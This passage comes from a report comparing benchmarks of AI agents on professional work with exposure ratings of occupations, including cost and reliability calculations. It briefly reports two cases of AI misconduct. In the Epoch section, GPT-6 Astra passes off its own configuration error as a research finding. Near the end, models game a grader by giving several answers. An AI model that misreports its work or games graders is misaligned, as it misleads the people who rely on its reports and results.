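A professional would notice most of these problems by opening the files before sending them. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents being unable to check and correct their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building design or playing a game.

The 2025 percentages may not describe current agents well, because some of the newer failures are less obvious. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it. The Center for AI Safety displays three of Fable 5's results, including the ring, and says none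 would be acceptable as finished work.

Even the 2025 agents did well on some projects. They separated vocals from a music track, created sound effects for a retro video game, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports and coded interactive charts. These projects mainly involved text, code, sound or single images, which AI models already handled well.

The time a job takes a person was a poor predictor of whether an agent could do it. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals, the agents did no worse on the longer ones. The agents can finish some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person.

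### Agents' Last Exam

A third test, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), has 1,490 task instances from 55 fields, including finance, law and brain imaging. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 250 professionals, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. The team derived the fields from O*NET and the US government's classification of occupations, leaving out sectors whose main work isn't digital. When the paper came out in June 2026, 323 of the instances were still awaiting final checks, and about 150 were public.

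Sun and colleagues wanted tasks that were whole pieces of work, with results a computer could check. Applying a colour filter to a video is their example of a task that is too small. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race is large enough, because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out of each frame and match the colours. Designing a game with monsters is also large enough, but nobody could write an objective test for the result.

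An agent gets a description of the task and up to five hours on a virtual computer with the input files and professional software it needs. It can't see the correct result. Some tasks resemble an accountant's work. In one, the agent turns a company's annual report to the US financial regulator into structured data and checks it against the original. In another, it reconstructs Apple's 2024 financial statement from the company's published documents.

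Computer programs do most of the grading, usually in two steps. For example, if the task is to plan the path of a cutting tool that will shape a metal part, the program first checks whether the tool would hit anything it shouldn't. If it would, the agent scores zero, however accurate the rest of the plan is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished part would match the right shape and gives a score between 0 and 1. For results that have to be judged visually, such as video clips, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and a program adds up the answers.

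The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent earns full credit, while the mean score is the average score over all tasks, including partial credit. GPT-5.5 had the best pass rate in the June paper, 24.0%, using Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. Fable 5 reached 22.0% using Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent.

In September, OpenAI reported 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, more than twice the best figure from June. Most of that difference comes from the scoring. OpenAI's table doesn't specify the measure, but its figures for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 match the mean scores on the *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard, published by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the test. The leaderboard also lists pass rates, and GPT-6 Astra's is only 34.2%. The two sets of tasks are almost the same, with 152 public tasks in the paper and 147 on the leaderboard.

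The 25-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two results comes entirely from partial credit on tasks it didn't fully complete. It earned an average of about 38% of the available credit on those tasks. Partial credit helps researchers detect small improvements, but the 34.2% full-completion rate is more relevant to an employer who needs finished work.

The public tasks come in three difficulty levels, which overlap slightly. The table compares the best pass rates in the June paper with later ones from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the same version of the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved all the later rates.

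| Level | Tasks | Best in June 2026 | Best on the later leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| All levels | about 150 | 24.0% | 38.2% |

The largest proportional gain was at the hardest level, from one completed task to six. With only 38 tasks, each success adds 2.6 percentage points, so the exact figures matter less than agents now completing some work that almost all of them failed in June.

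Snorkel AI has since archived this version. The company's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports results on a new set of 122 public tasks. In the company's most recent summary, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with a pass rate of 47.5%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 46.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 24.0% from June. In the same harness, GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of the new tasks and 34.2% of the old ones, so part of the apparent rise comes from the change in tasks.

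Sun and colleagues also examined why Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, failed. In roughly three-quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. It often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote a short program instead of using the software a professional would have chosen. About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for software with windows and menus, but most agents seldom used such software. The breakdown of failures covers only one agent, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the proportions may have changed.

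Results also varied a lot between fields. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50% to 55% in business and law, and less than 25% in education. The researchers suggest that models get more practice with tools in fields close to coding. For the accountant, the business score is encouraging but not very informative, because it includes partial credit and covers many kinds of work besides accounting.

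### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch AI's test began when Anson Ho, one of its senior researchers, tried to get AI to do his job. The AI failed every task he gave it. Epoch later expanded the idea into 11 tasks in five categories of work. Agents have to gather background information themselves, as an employee would, whereas GDPval supplies it at the start.

Epoch's grading rubric lists the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to let AI take over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the top score in October 2026, at 65%. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions in every case if an employee had submitted it.

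The next generation of models didn't change that conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. For example, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple one.

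GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. A busy manager might well have believed it, because the report gave a plausible explanation for a real pattern in the data.

Some requirements are also much easier to meet than others. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. An average of 65% may therefore mean that they met the easier requirements and missed the ones that take up most of an expert's time.

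Epoch is a single research organisation whose work isn't typical of most offices, but its staff know what they need from each task and would bear the consequences of accepting poor work. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch has partly automated that step and removed the task from the test. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score will understate progress.

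### Current scores and the rate of improvement

| Test | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rank the AI's work above a human expert's or level with it | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Most evaluators think a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good a response to the brief as the professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
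| Agents' Last Exam | The agent earns full credit on the task | 47.5% (GPT-6.2 Astra, version 1.1, late 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | The work meets every requirement for an employee's work | No model met the standard in October or November 2026; the leaders met 65% of the requirements in October |

Agents are improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in about eight months, partly because of better harnesses and larger budgets. The best pass rate on the original version of Agents' Last Exam rose from 24.0% to 38.2% in less than half a year.

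GDPval results cover a longer period, though they end earlier. OpenAI's announcement is inconsistent about how much performance improved between GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, and GPT-5, released in summer 2025. It more than doubled according to the text and more than tripled according to a caption. Either way, the improvement began well before the other tests existed.

The cost of a given level of performance is falling even faster. On the original Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 passed 26.6% of the tasks at an estimated cost of $602 for the whole set. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, passed 25.0% for $21. Both used Codex, and the cost fell by about 97% for nearly the same pass rate. At 14 cents per task, an employer could afford to let the agent try almost anything, but someone would still have to check the results because only about a quarter would be right.

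## What happens when the same tasks are rated and tested?

Most exposure ratings and agent tests cover different work, so part of the gap between them could come from the choice of tasks. A fairer comparison would have AI attempt tasks that a rater thinks it could speed up. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) did this for 6,648 O*NET tasks. Workers with experience in each occupation judged 60% of the answers usable without edits. That is far higher than any score on the Remote Labor Index, but 40% of the answers were still not usable as written.

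### From rating to graded answer

The MIT researchers first had GPT-4 rate exposure by estimating how much time a text-only language model would save on each of 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 sorted the tasks into five bands, from savings of 10% or less to savings above 75%. The researchers dropped the lowest band and kept the other 11,768 tasks (62.6%). Their cutoff was much lower than the 50% saving that Eloundou and colleagues required. A scientific experiment could pass, for instance, because AI would help write up the protocol.

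GPT-5 then turned each task statement into six task instances of about 150 words. It checked that each instance represented a meaningful part of the task, needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information.

One task on the list is to "prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes". In the tested instance, a restaurant's till has failed and the server has to write three bills for a table of five. The bills involve half-price starters, different taxes on food and alcohol, a free dish and a gift card. Two of the bills split a $12 plate of calamari, which is $6 after the discount, so each should include $3 for it. One model put $6 on each. The rest of its arithmetic was right, but both bills were $3.24 too high.

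Mertens and colleagues collected answers from 41 models, with five models attempting each instance. The models were released between June 2023 and August 2025 and ranged from small, old ones such as Llama 2 7B to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model wrote a single answer of up to 700 words per instance, with no tools and no chance to revise, so the models weren't working as agents.

The graders were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative of the task, then scored the five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. Nobody told them that AI had written the answers. The researchers replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because graders had failed attention checks, rushed or contradicted themselves.

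| Minimum score | What it means | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Meets the task's minimum requirements without edits | 60.0% |
| 8 | As good as an average worker's answer, without edits | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's answer, without edits | 27.0% |

Scores of 4 to 6 meant that an answer was useful after editing, and no more than a tenth of the answers scored lower. By this looser standard, the rating and the test agree well. GPT-4 had predicted that AI would save some time on these tasks, and graders usually found something in the answers that a worker could build on.

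### How far does the 60% carry over to current models and real jobs?

The 60% average includes weaker models, which lower it. Mertens and colleagues also tracked each quarter's leading models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, these models' acceptance rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, it rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

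Extending that trend to December 2026 gives about 81% for the same hour-and-a-half tasks. This is only an extrapolation, since the study includes no model released after August 2025. The researchers project 88% to 97% for most of the tasks by 2030. They treat this range as an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace even if computing power becomes harder to scale up.

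Mertens, quoted in Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, warns that these rates don't imply "a corresponding share of tasks can or should be automated today". The models received all the information they needed in the prompt, whereas a worker often has to find it first.

The answers were also short. One instance that graders thought would take a week is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. The programme has to include selection criteria, a curriculum, mentoring, job rotations and a plan for measuring results, and stay within a $150,000 budget. A professional who spent a week on this would almost certainly write more than 700 words.

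The word limit may have affected more answers than Mertens and colleagues think. They argue that it made little difference in most cases because 84% of the answers were under 600 words, but the models were told about the limit and may have left things out to stay well within it.

Another instance suggests that even an answer regarded as good could be incomplete. The O*NET task is to train people to use computer systems. The instance requires a plan for a live session with 25 staff, a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. The answer that the researchers present as a good example is much more specific than the bad one they print beside it, but it contains neither the guide nor the quiz. The plan has the trainer send staff a link to each, so someone would still have to write them.

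These features help explain why GPT-5 was among the leading models here but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Freelance clients want the finished 3D model or video, while these graders judged a page or two of text. The tasks here were also shorter, with a median of 2.75 hours compared with 11.5 in the Remote Labor Index.

### Do more exposed occupations get better results?

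Acceptance rates are lower in the kinds of work where more tasks passed GPT-4's filter. They should be higher if a high exposure rating meant that AI did the work well. The table shows six of the study's 22 job families, which are O*NET's groups of occupations. The shares of tasks passing the filter come from the March 2026 version of the paper by Mertens and colleagues, and the acceptance rates, which count scores of 7 or higher, come from the July version.

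| Job family | Tasks passing the filter | Acceptance rate on tested tasks | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 55.6% | 52% |
| Business and financial operations | 93% | 55.6% | 52% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Office and administrative support | 81% | 63.9% | 52% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 29% | 69.0% | 20% |
| Construction and extraction | 18% | 68.4% | 12% |

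Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate of the 22 families, and installation and repair had the highest. Families with a larger share of tasks passing the filter tended to have lower acceptance rates (a correlation of −0.86), though a reader of exposure ratings might expect the opposite.

Chance is unlikely to explain why legal work ranked lowest and repair highest. The exact legal percentage is uncertain because it comes from only 600 ratings of about 120 instances. But legal work was also lowest (47%) and repair highest (73%) in the March version, when Mertens and colleagues had less than a third of the ratings.

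The 69.0% describes AI's performance on a small and favourable sample of repair work, so it doesn't mean that AI is better at repairing boilers than at practising law. The filter removed 71% of repair tasks, presumably because most of them require manual work. Of the tasks that remained, the models attempted only the part that someone could do in writing. A model might plan an inspection or explain how to trace a fault, but it wouldn't have to open the boiler. Legal work consists largely of reading and writing, so the test covered far more of it, including the difficult parts.

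The instances probably added to the difference. GPT-5 had instructions to match their difficulty to the education and training usual in each occupation, and to keep the language plain for manual jobs, so a lawyer's instance was probably harder than a mechanic's. The graders differed too, since people from each occupation judged the answers to that occupation's instances. Lawyers may expect more of a written document than mechanics do, because their clients pay for documents. The published results can't separate these explanations.

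Multiplying the two percentages corrects for the filter and gives a rough estimate of the share of all tasks in a family for which AI would produce a usable written answer, assuming it would fail every task the filter removed. The estimate is 52% for computer and mathematical work, 42% for legal work and 20% for repair, which restores the order that exposure ratings would suggest.

The order of the 22 families changes slightly between the share of tasks passing the filter and the product. Legal work is joint fourth by share but tenth by product. Office and administrative work is joint eighth by share and level with computing and business by product. Someone who used the filter alone would overestimate how much of a lawyer's work AI could do compared with a clerk's.

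However, the fact that the ranking reappears is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because it follows almost automatically from multiplying the two rates. The share passing the filter varies about fivefold between families, from 18% to 94%, while the acceptance rate varies only from 49.8% to 69.0%. With any acceptance rates in that range, the product would rank the families in much the same order as the filter does.

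The calculation also depends on the assumption about untested tasks. That assumption is safe for repair work, since a text-only model can't replace a valve, but less safe for office work, where GPT-4 may have removed some tasks that AI could do.

The study could have tested the ratings better, because GPT-4 had sorted the tasks that passed into four bands, from savings of 10–25% to more than 75%. If the ratings contain useful information about quality, answers in the top band should be usable more often than those in the bottom band. Mertens and colleagues break down their results by job family, model and task length, but not by band. Their study therefore shows that AI does fairly well on tasks rated as exposed, but not whether it does better on those rated higher.

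### Tasks that need software

Text-only answers come closest to testing the E1 label, which marks tasks that AI could speed up by itself. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to the E2 label, which marks tasks that also require added software. They combined 130 O*NET tasks from nine occupations with more than 1,000 software tools and generated almost 5,000 workplace scenarios.

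In one scenario, a human resources specialist wants to test a software engineer's programming skills. The agent has to find the engineer in the employee system, check that she has a day of training leave left, write a question, build the quiz, schedule the exam for a particular day and send back the link. Each step requires a tool call, an instruction the model sends to a piece of software. The answer key lists the right tools and the details the agent should give them, such as the employee's number.

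The agent ran on Kimi-k2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. It usually carried out the right steps in the right order, scoring an average of 4.08 out of 5 for its workflow, where a 4 means it used the correct sequence of tools with minor gaps. But it got only about 60% of the required tool calls right. An agent can use the right tool at the right step and still get the details wrong, for example by booking an exam for the wrong person.

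Its reports to the user weren't fully reliable either. It averaged 3.7 out of 5 on whether its statements matched what the tools had returned. A score of 3 means the key statements have support but some notable claims have none, and a 4 means most statements have support. Only a small proportion of scenarios scored highly on every measure.

Someone rating the exposure of "schedule or administer skill tests" can easily picture the main steps and see that AI could handle them. The errors Somerstep and colleagues found were mostly in details that a one-line description doesn't mention. When scenarios involved more tools, tool calls became less accurate, while workflow scores barely changed.

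The exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios, attempted them and simulated the software. If the model was wrong about how a leave-management system works, the same mistake could appear in the request, the answer key and the simulated system's replies. The agent would then get full marks for work that would fail in a real office. AI also marked the work, and the test includes no human results for comparison.

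Simulation also avoided problems that agents have with real tools. When Somerstep and colleagues checked 1,520 real tool servers, which are programs that connect AI models to other software, an agent could connect to only 627 without buying access or obtaining special keys. On those servers, only about a third of the tools returned useful data when called. The E2 label depends on whether suitable software is easy to imagine, but much of this software already existed and didn't work.

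Some features of the test make the agent look worse than it was. If the answer key included a call to a tool the agent never used, the agent automatically got no credit for that call, even if it had found another way to do the job. It's hard to know whether these penalties outweigh the advantages of simulated software.

### Exams that AI writes and marks

Language models can also produce the whole test, as del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) showed in *Self-Building Benchmarks*. They started with 2,058 core O*NET tasks in business and finance, computing and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials that each task required. The researchers then kept the 149 tasks (about 7%) that someone could do remotely, using only text and data, and that were suitable for a practical exam.

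The same three job families were among those with the most tasks passing GPT-4's filter in the MIT study:

| Job family | AI could save more than 10% of the time | Suitable for a text-only exam |
|---|---|---|
| Business and financial operations | 93% | 9.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 3.9% |
| Management | 91% | 6.9% |

An AI model labelled the tasks in both columns, assuming that the AI doing the work could handle only text. A task belongs in the first column if AI can help with some of it, perhaps by drafting an email, while it belongs in the second only if a candidate could demonstrate it without images, a web browser or specialised software. Almost all of these tasks are exposed by the looser first definition, but very few are suitable for testing a chatbot by itself. This is one reason why a large share of exposed tasks has no test result to compare with the rating.

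Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each tried to write an exam for each of the 149 tasks, including the instructions, invented data, an answer key and a program to mark submissions. An exam counted as valid only if its own answer key got full or nearly full marks and it passed several other checks. About 83% of Claude's exams and 78% of Gemini's were valid, but only 16% of o3's. One rejected exam for programmers was supposed to involve correcting faulty software, but the answer form only required candidates to report whether they had passed.

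Thirteen models took the exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest median score, 79%. It had also written more of the valid exams than any other model, which may have raised its score. Four other models had medians between 76% and 78%. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5% and those released in 2025 averaged 66.5%.

Some of that improvement came from following instructions better. Almost half of GPT-4o's submissions were invalid, often because it explained how to take the exam instead of taking it. An employer would find such an answer useless, so the low score is fair. But it doesn't show that GPT-4o lacked the accounting or planning skills the exam was meant to measure.

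Scores varied widely between tasks. The models averaged 98.1% on helping to develop an annual budget and 12.9% on calculating revenue, sales and expenses. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler suggest that models are good at discussing a problem and much worse at carrying out the calculations. However, the models averaged 81.0% on calculating the subtotals, taxes and shipping costs for a customer's order.

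Two other tasks are harder to explain with any theory about types of work. The average was 85.6% on "prepare and manage distance learning program budgets" and 30.3% on "prepare and manage biomass plant budgets". A rater who saw only these descriptions would have little reason to label them differently. The difference may come from the budgets themselves or from the particular exams the AI happened to write.

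Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the exam. For 13 tasks, all three models produced a valid exam, so scores can be compared on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72% on the exams Gemini wrote, 54% on the exams it wrote itself and 26% on the exams o3 wrote. The task statements and the model taking the exams were the same, so the 46-point range came from how the exam writers turned each statement into a specific instance of the task.

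Thirteen tasks are too few for precise conclusions, and o3's exams may have been faulty rather than difficult. But an exposure rating applies to the task statement, which was the same for all three sets of exams, so no rating could have been right about all three if someone had used it to predict the score.

The study's biggest weakness is that it has no human scores. One task, which is close to the accountant's work of checking financial statements, asks a budget analyst to examine estimates for "completeness, accuracy, and conformance with procedures and regulations". The models averaged 18.6% on it. This could mean that they check figures badly, or that the answer key is wrong and an experienced analyst would also have failed. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that their exams need checking against human performance.

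### What can a rating predict?

Exposure ratings seem fairly good at identifying work that AI can usefully draft. The strongest evidence is that graders in the MIT study found at most a tenth of the answers useless, even though the study included many older models. The ratings also give a rough idea of how much of an occupation AI could attempt, which is why repair work ranks below legal work again once the tasks that failed the filter are counted as failures.

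None of these studies tested the tasks that raters had ruled out, so they can't show how often a low rating is wrong. Anthropic's usage records are better evidence on that point, because tasks labelled E0 account for very little of the usage.

The ratings are a poor guide to whether an answer will be usable without changes. The job families with the most exposed tasks had lower acceptance rates, and scores for a single set of task statements ranged from 26% to 72% depending on who wrote the exam. An accountant whose job has a 100% exposure score can reasonably expect AI to help with much of her written work. In the MIT study, 55.6% of answers in business and financial occupations were usable without edits, but that average covers jobs as different as tax preparation and event planning. The accountant would need to give AI her company's second-quarter statements, or very similar ones, and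 review its work to find out whether it can check them.

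## How can a task be exposed if agents often fail it?

A task can have both a high exposure rating and a high failure rate because the rating describes a worker using AI, while the failure rate measures AI working alone. A worker can save more than half her time with an AI that often fails, as long as she can spot the failures quickly and fix them without starting again.

Suppose an accountant takes 60 minutes to check a small company's statements by hand. If she lets an AI model try first, the time she can expect to spend is:

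expected time = M + R + (1 − p) × F

M is the time to run the model, R is the time she spends reviewing the result, p is the probability that the result is acceptable, and F is the time to repair it if it isn't.

Let the model take 2 minutes and the review 8, and let 60% of the results be acceptable. If she can repair a failed result in 30 minutes, her expected time is:

2 + 8 + (0.4 × 30) = 22 minutes

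She saves 63% of her time, which passes the 50% threshold in the 2023 rubric. The task is therefore correctly rated as exposed, even though AI would fail four times in ten in an agent test on the same work.

Now suppose that a failed result is useless and she has to redo the whole task, so that F is 60:

2 + 8 + (0.4 × 60) = 34 minutes

She saves only 43%, and the task no longer counts as exposed, although the AI is exactly as good as before.

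Repair time matters even more when acceptance rates are low. With 30-minute repairs, the task would still count as exposed if the AI failed two times out of three. But if the accountant has to start again after every failure, the share of her time that she saves is:

share saved = p − (M + R) / (time by hand)

She can't save half her time this way unless the AI succeeds more than half the time. So a high exposure rating and an acceptance rate below 50% can both be right only if workers can use part of the AI's failed work.

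Failed work can often be salvaged when it is text. In the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, at least three-quarters of the answers that weren't usable as written were still useful after editing. The failures in the Remote Labor Index look harder to salvage, since a freelancer can do little with a childlike drawing or a file that won't open. If freelancers had to redo every failed project, an agent with the best acceptance rate so far, 15.8%, would save them at most about 16% of their time, even if reviewing its work took no time. Partial scores, such as the 65% in Epoch's test, suggest that failed work contains usable parts, but they don't show how long the rest would take to fix.

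### GDPval's time and cost calculation

GDPval provides real numbers for most of the formula. The 12% gain that Patwardhan and colleagues found for GPT-5 assumes that an expert redoes failed work from scratch. They made the same calculation for three older OpenAI models and for cost as well as time. They also considered an expert who keeps asking the model to try again until the result is good enough.

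The table shows how many times faster or cheaper an expert using the model would be than one working alone. A number below 1 means using the model is slower or more expensive.

| Model | Results preferred to the expert's | One try: speed | One try: cost | Repeated tries: speed | Repeated tries: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
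| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.63 |

An expert who tried GPT-4o first would take about 15% longer than one who did the task by hand, because she would spend 109 minutes reviewing work she usually had to throw away. Running a model and reviewing its work takes about 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so a model saves time only if experts accept its work more than about 28% of the time.

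The price of the AI hardly matters, since GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, while the expert's review cost $86 and doing the task by hand cost $361. Review time also limits how much a better model can help. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even if GPT-5 never failed, an expert who reviewed every result could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one working alone.

The 109 minutes may be too high for an expert's own work, because it is how long graders took on tasks they were seeing for the first time. Someone who already knew the client and the files would probably be quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect experts to review faster with practice and to write better prompts after a failure. However, their calculation leaves out the time it takes to write the initial request.

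On these numbers, the average GDPval task falls well short of the 50% threshold. An expert who redid every failed result would need to accept about 78% of the results to halve her time. At GPT-5's actual rate of 39%, she could still halve it if she could repair a failed result in 145 minutes, a little over a third of the time the task takes by hand, but nobody measured how long repairs took.

### How bad were GPT-5's failures?

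There is some evidence that many of GPT-5's failures needed little or no repair. Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts rate GPT-5 results that the original graders had judged worse than the human's. The most common rating, given to almost half of them, was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was better. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

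If that 29% applies to all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its results overall were unfit for use. An expert who redid only those would spend:

4.5 + 109 + (0.18 × 404) ≈ 186 minutes

That is 54% less than the 404 minutes the task takes by hand. On the same tasks, the same model makes an expert 12% faster if she requires work as good as her own, and more than twice as fast if she accepts work that is good enough. The 2023 rubric requires equal quality, so the second figure doesn't make the task exposed under it. But a rater who reads a one-line description could easily have the looser standard in mind, and many employers would be happy with it.

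The catastrophic failures support the opposite conclusion. They were harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or giving the wrong diagnosis. They made up about 3% of the losses, or roughly one in 55 of all GPT-5's results. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation doesn't include the cost of such mistakes.

GPT-5 saves an expert 44 minutes per task if she redoes every failure. By a rough estimate, if she missed every catastrophic result, that saving would disappear once each one did harm worth more than about 40 hours of her work, or one working week. If she caught nine out of ten, each one she missed would have to do harm worth ten weeks. A wrong diagnosis or a fraud case could easily do that much harm, but a rude email probably wouldn't.

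### Timing people at work

A more direct way to measure potential speed-up is to time people with and without AI, though the results vary widely. Lijo cites a study in which programmers finished a task 56% faster with an AI assistant, and another by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers using early-2025 tools took 19% longer. In a third study, consultants using AI were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. On a task chosen because the model handled it badly, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

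A study that measured only time would count that last result as a saving. Lijo argues that studies should also count the errors left in the finished work and report how much harm an error must do before the AI stops being worthwhile. For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task but adds three uncaught errors per hundred tasks, it is worthwhile only if an error does less harm than losing 600 minutes.

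Experiments like METR's also can't establish which individual tasks AI helped with. Each programming task in the METR study was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The average slowdown of 19% therefore can't show that a rater was wrong to call any particular task exposed.

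### How reliable must AI be to work unchecked?

The accountant could save another 8 minutes by using the AI's results without reviewing them. Errors would then reach her client, and each would cost C minutes to find, explain and put right. Her expected time would be M + (1 − p) × C. Skipping the review pays only if the expected cost of uncaught errors is less than the cost of reviewing and repairing:

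(1 − p) × C < R + (1 − p) × F

Rearranging gives the highest failure rate at which she should skip the review:

1 − p < R / (C − F)

If an uncaught error wastes 600 minutes, repairing a caught one takes 30 and the review takes 8, skipping the review saves time only when the AI's error rate is below 8/570, or about 1.4%. The AI would have to be right more than 98.6% of the time.

So AI can help with this task at an acceptance rate of 60%, but it would need 98.6% to do it unsupervised. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

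The MIT study suggests that even an 80% acceptance rate can be hard to reach. Its leading models had acceptance rates above 70% on hour-and-a-half tasks but never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. Acceptance rates fell slowly as tasks got longer, so raising the required rate from 70% to 80% ruled out all but the shortest tasks.

Newer models have probably improved on those figures, but even the researchers' upper-bound projection for 2030 is below 98.6%. They expect near-perfect success rates by the standard of an average worker around 2035 if progress continues at its current pace. Using some of these answers unchecked before then could still make sense, because many of the failures would waste far less than 600 minutes.

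The accountant would also have to establish that her AI was reliable enough. By Lijo's method, she would need to check about 212 results and find no errors to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1.4%. A high score on a public test can't replace those checks, because her clients' accounts may be harder than the test.

### Success on one run and on every run

An accountant who checks statements every quarter needs an AI that gets them right each time. Most tests report the average success rate over single runs, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed if it tried the same task again.

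Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) measured this in *APEX-Agents*, a test with 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Professionals estimated that the tasks would take them 1.8 hours on average. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio using the share price from one file and the earnings from another. Each task has about four criteria, and a result passes only if it meets all of them. Each agent tried each task eight times.

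OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 23.0% of single runs. In eight runs of each task, it solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once and 11.0% every time. It therefore solved 29% in some runs but not others, and never solved the remaining 60%. If it had the same 23% chance on every task and every run, it would have solved 88% of the tasks at least once and almost none all eight times.

This pattern makes repeated tries less useful than GDPval's calculation implies. The calculation uses the same chance of success for every try, however often the model has failed. If GPT-5's failures were also concentrated on certain tasks, an expert who kept trying would waste a lot of time on the ones it couldn't do, and the real speed-up would be lower than 1.39. Better prompts after each failure could make up some of the difference.

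Newer agents score much higher, but many of their successes are still inconsistent. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an agent spends a simulated day in an office job with colleagues played by AI models. The work is fairly easy, such as updating a schedule or sending an email, and the hard part is knowing what to tell people and when to ask for approval. The table compares the best agent in that November 2026 test with two from the original APEX-Agents.

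| Test and agent | Runs per task | Solved at least once | Average single run | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 | 8 | 40.0% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 36.7% | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| CoworkerBench, GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 84.0% | 68.2% | 50.0% |

The first and last figures in each row depend on the number of runs, so they can't be compared between the two tests. But on a third of the CoworkerBench tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on some days and failed on others. Someone who tried it once on one of these tasks and got a good result would have been wrong to rely on it for that task.

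A revised version of APEX-Agents shows a similar gap. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that Fable 5.1 had the top single-run score in September, at 68.6%, and that GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of the tasks on all four runs. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* has since listed a single-run score of 82.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These scores aren't comparable with those from January, because the new version has clearer tasks and a stricter grader.

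The grader became stricter because some models had learned to give several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. The old grader passed these responses if any of the answers was right, but the new one gives them no credit. A banker who received three valuations would still have to work out which one to use, so a response like this leaves part of the job to the reviewer.

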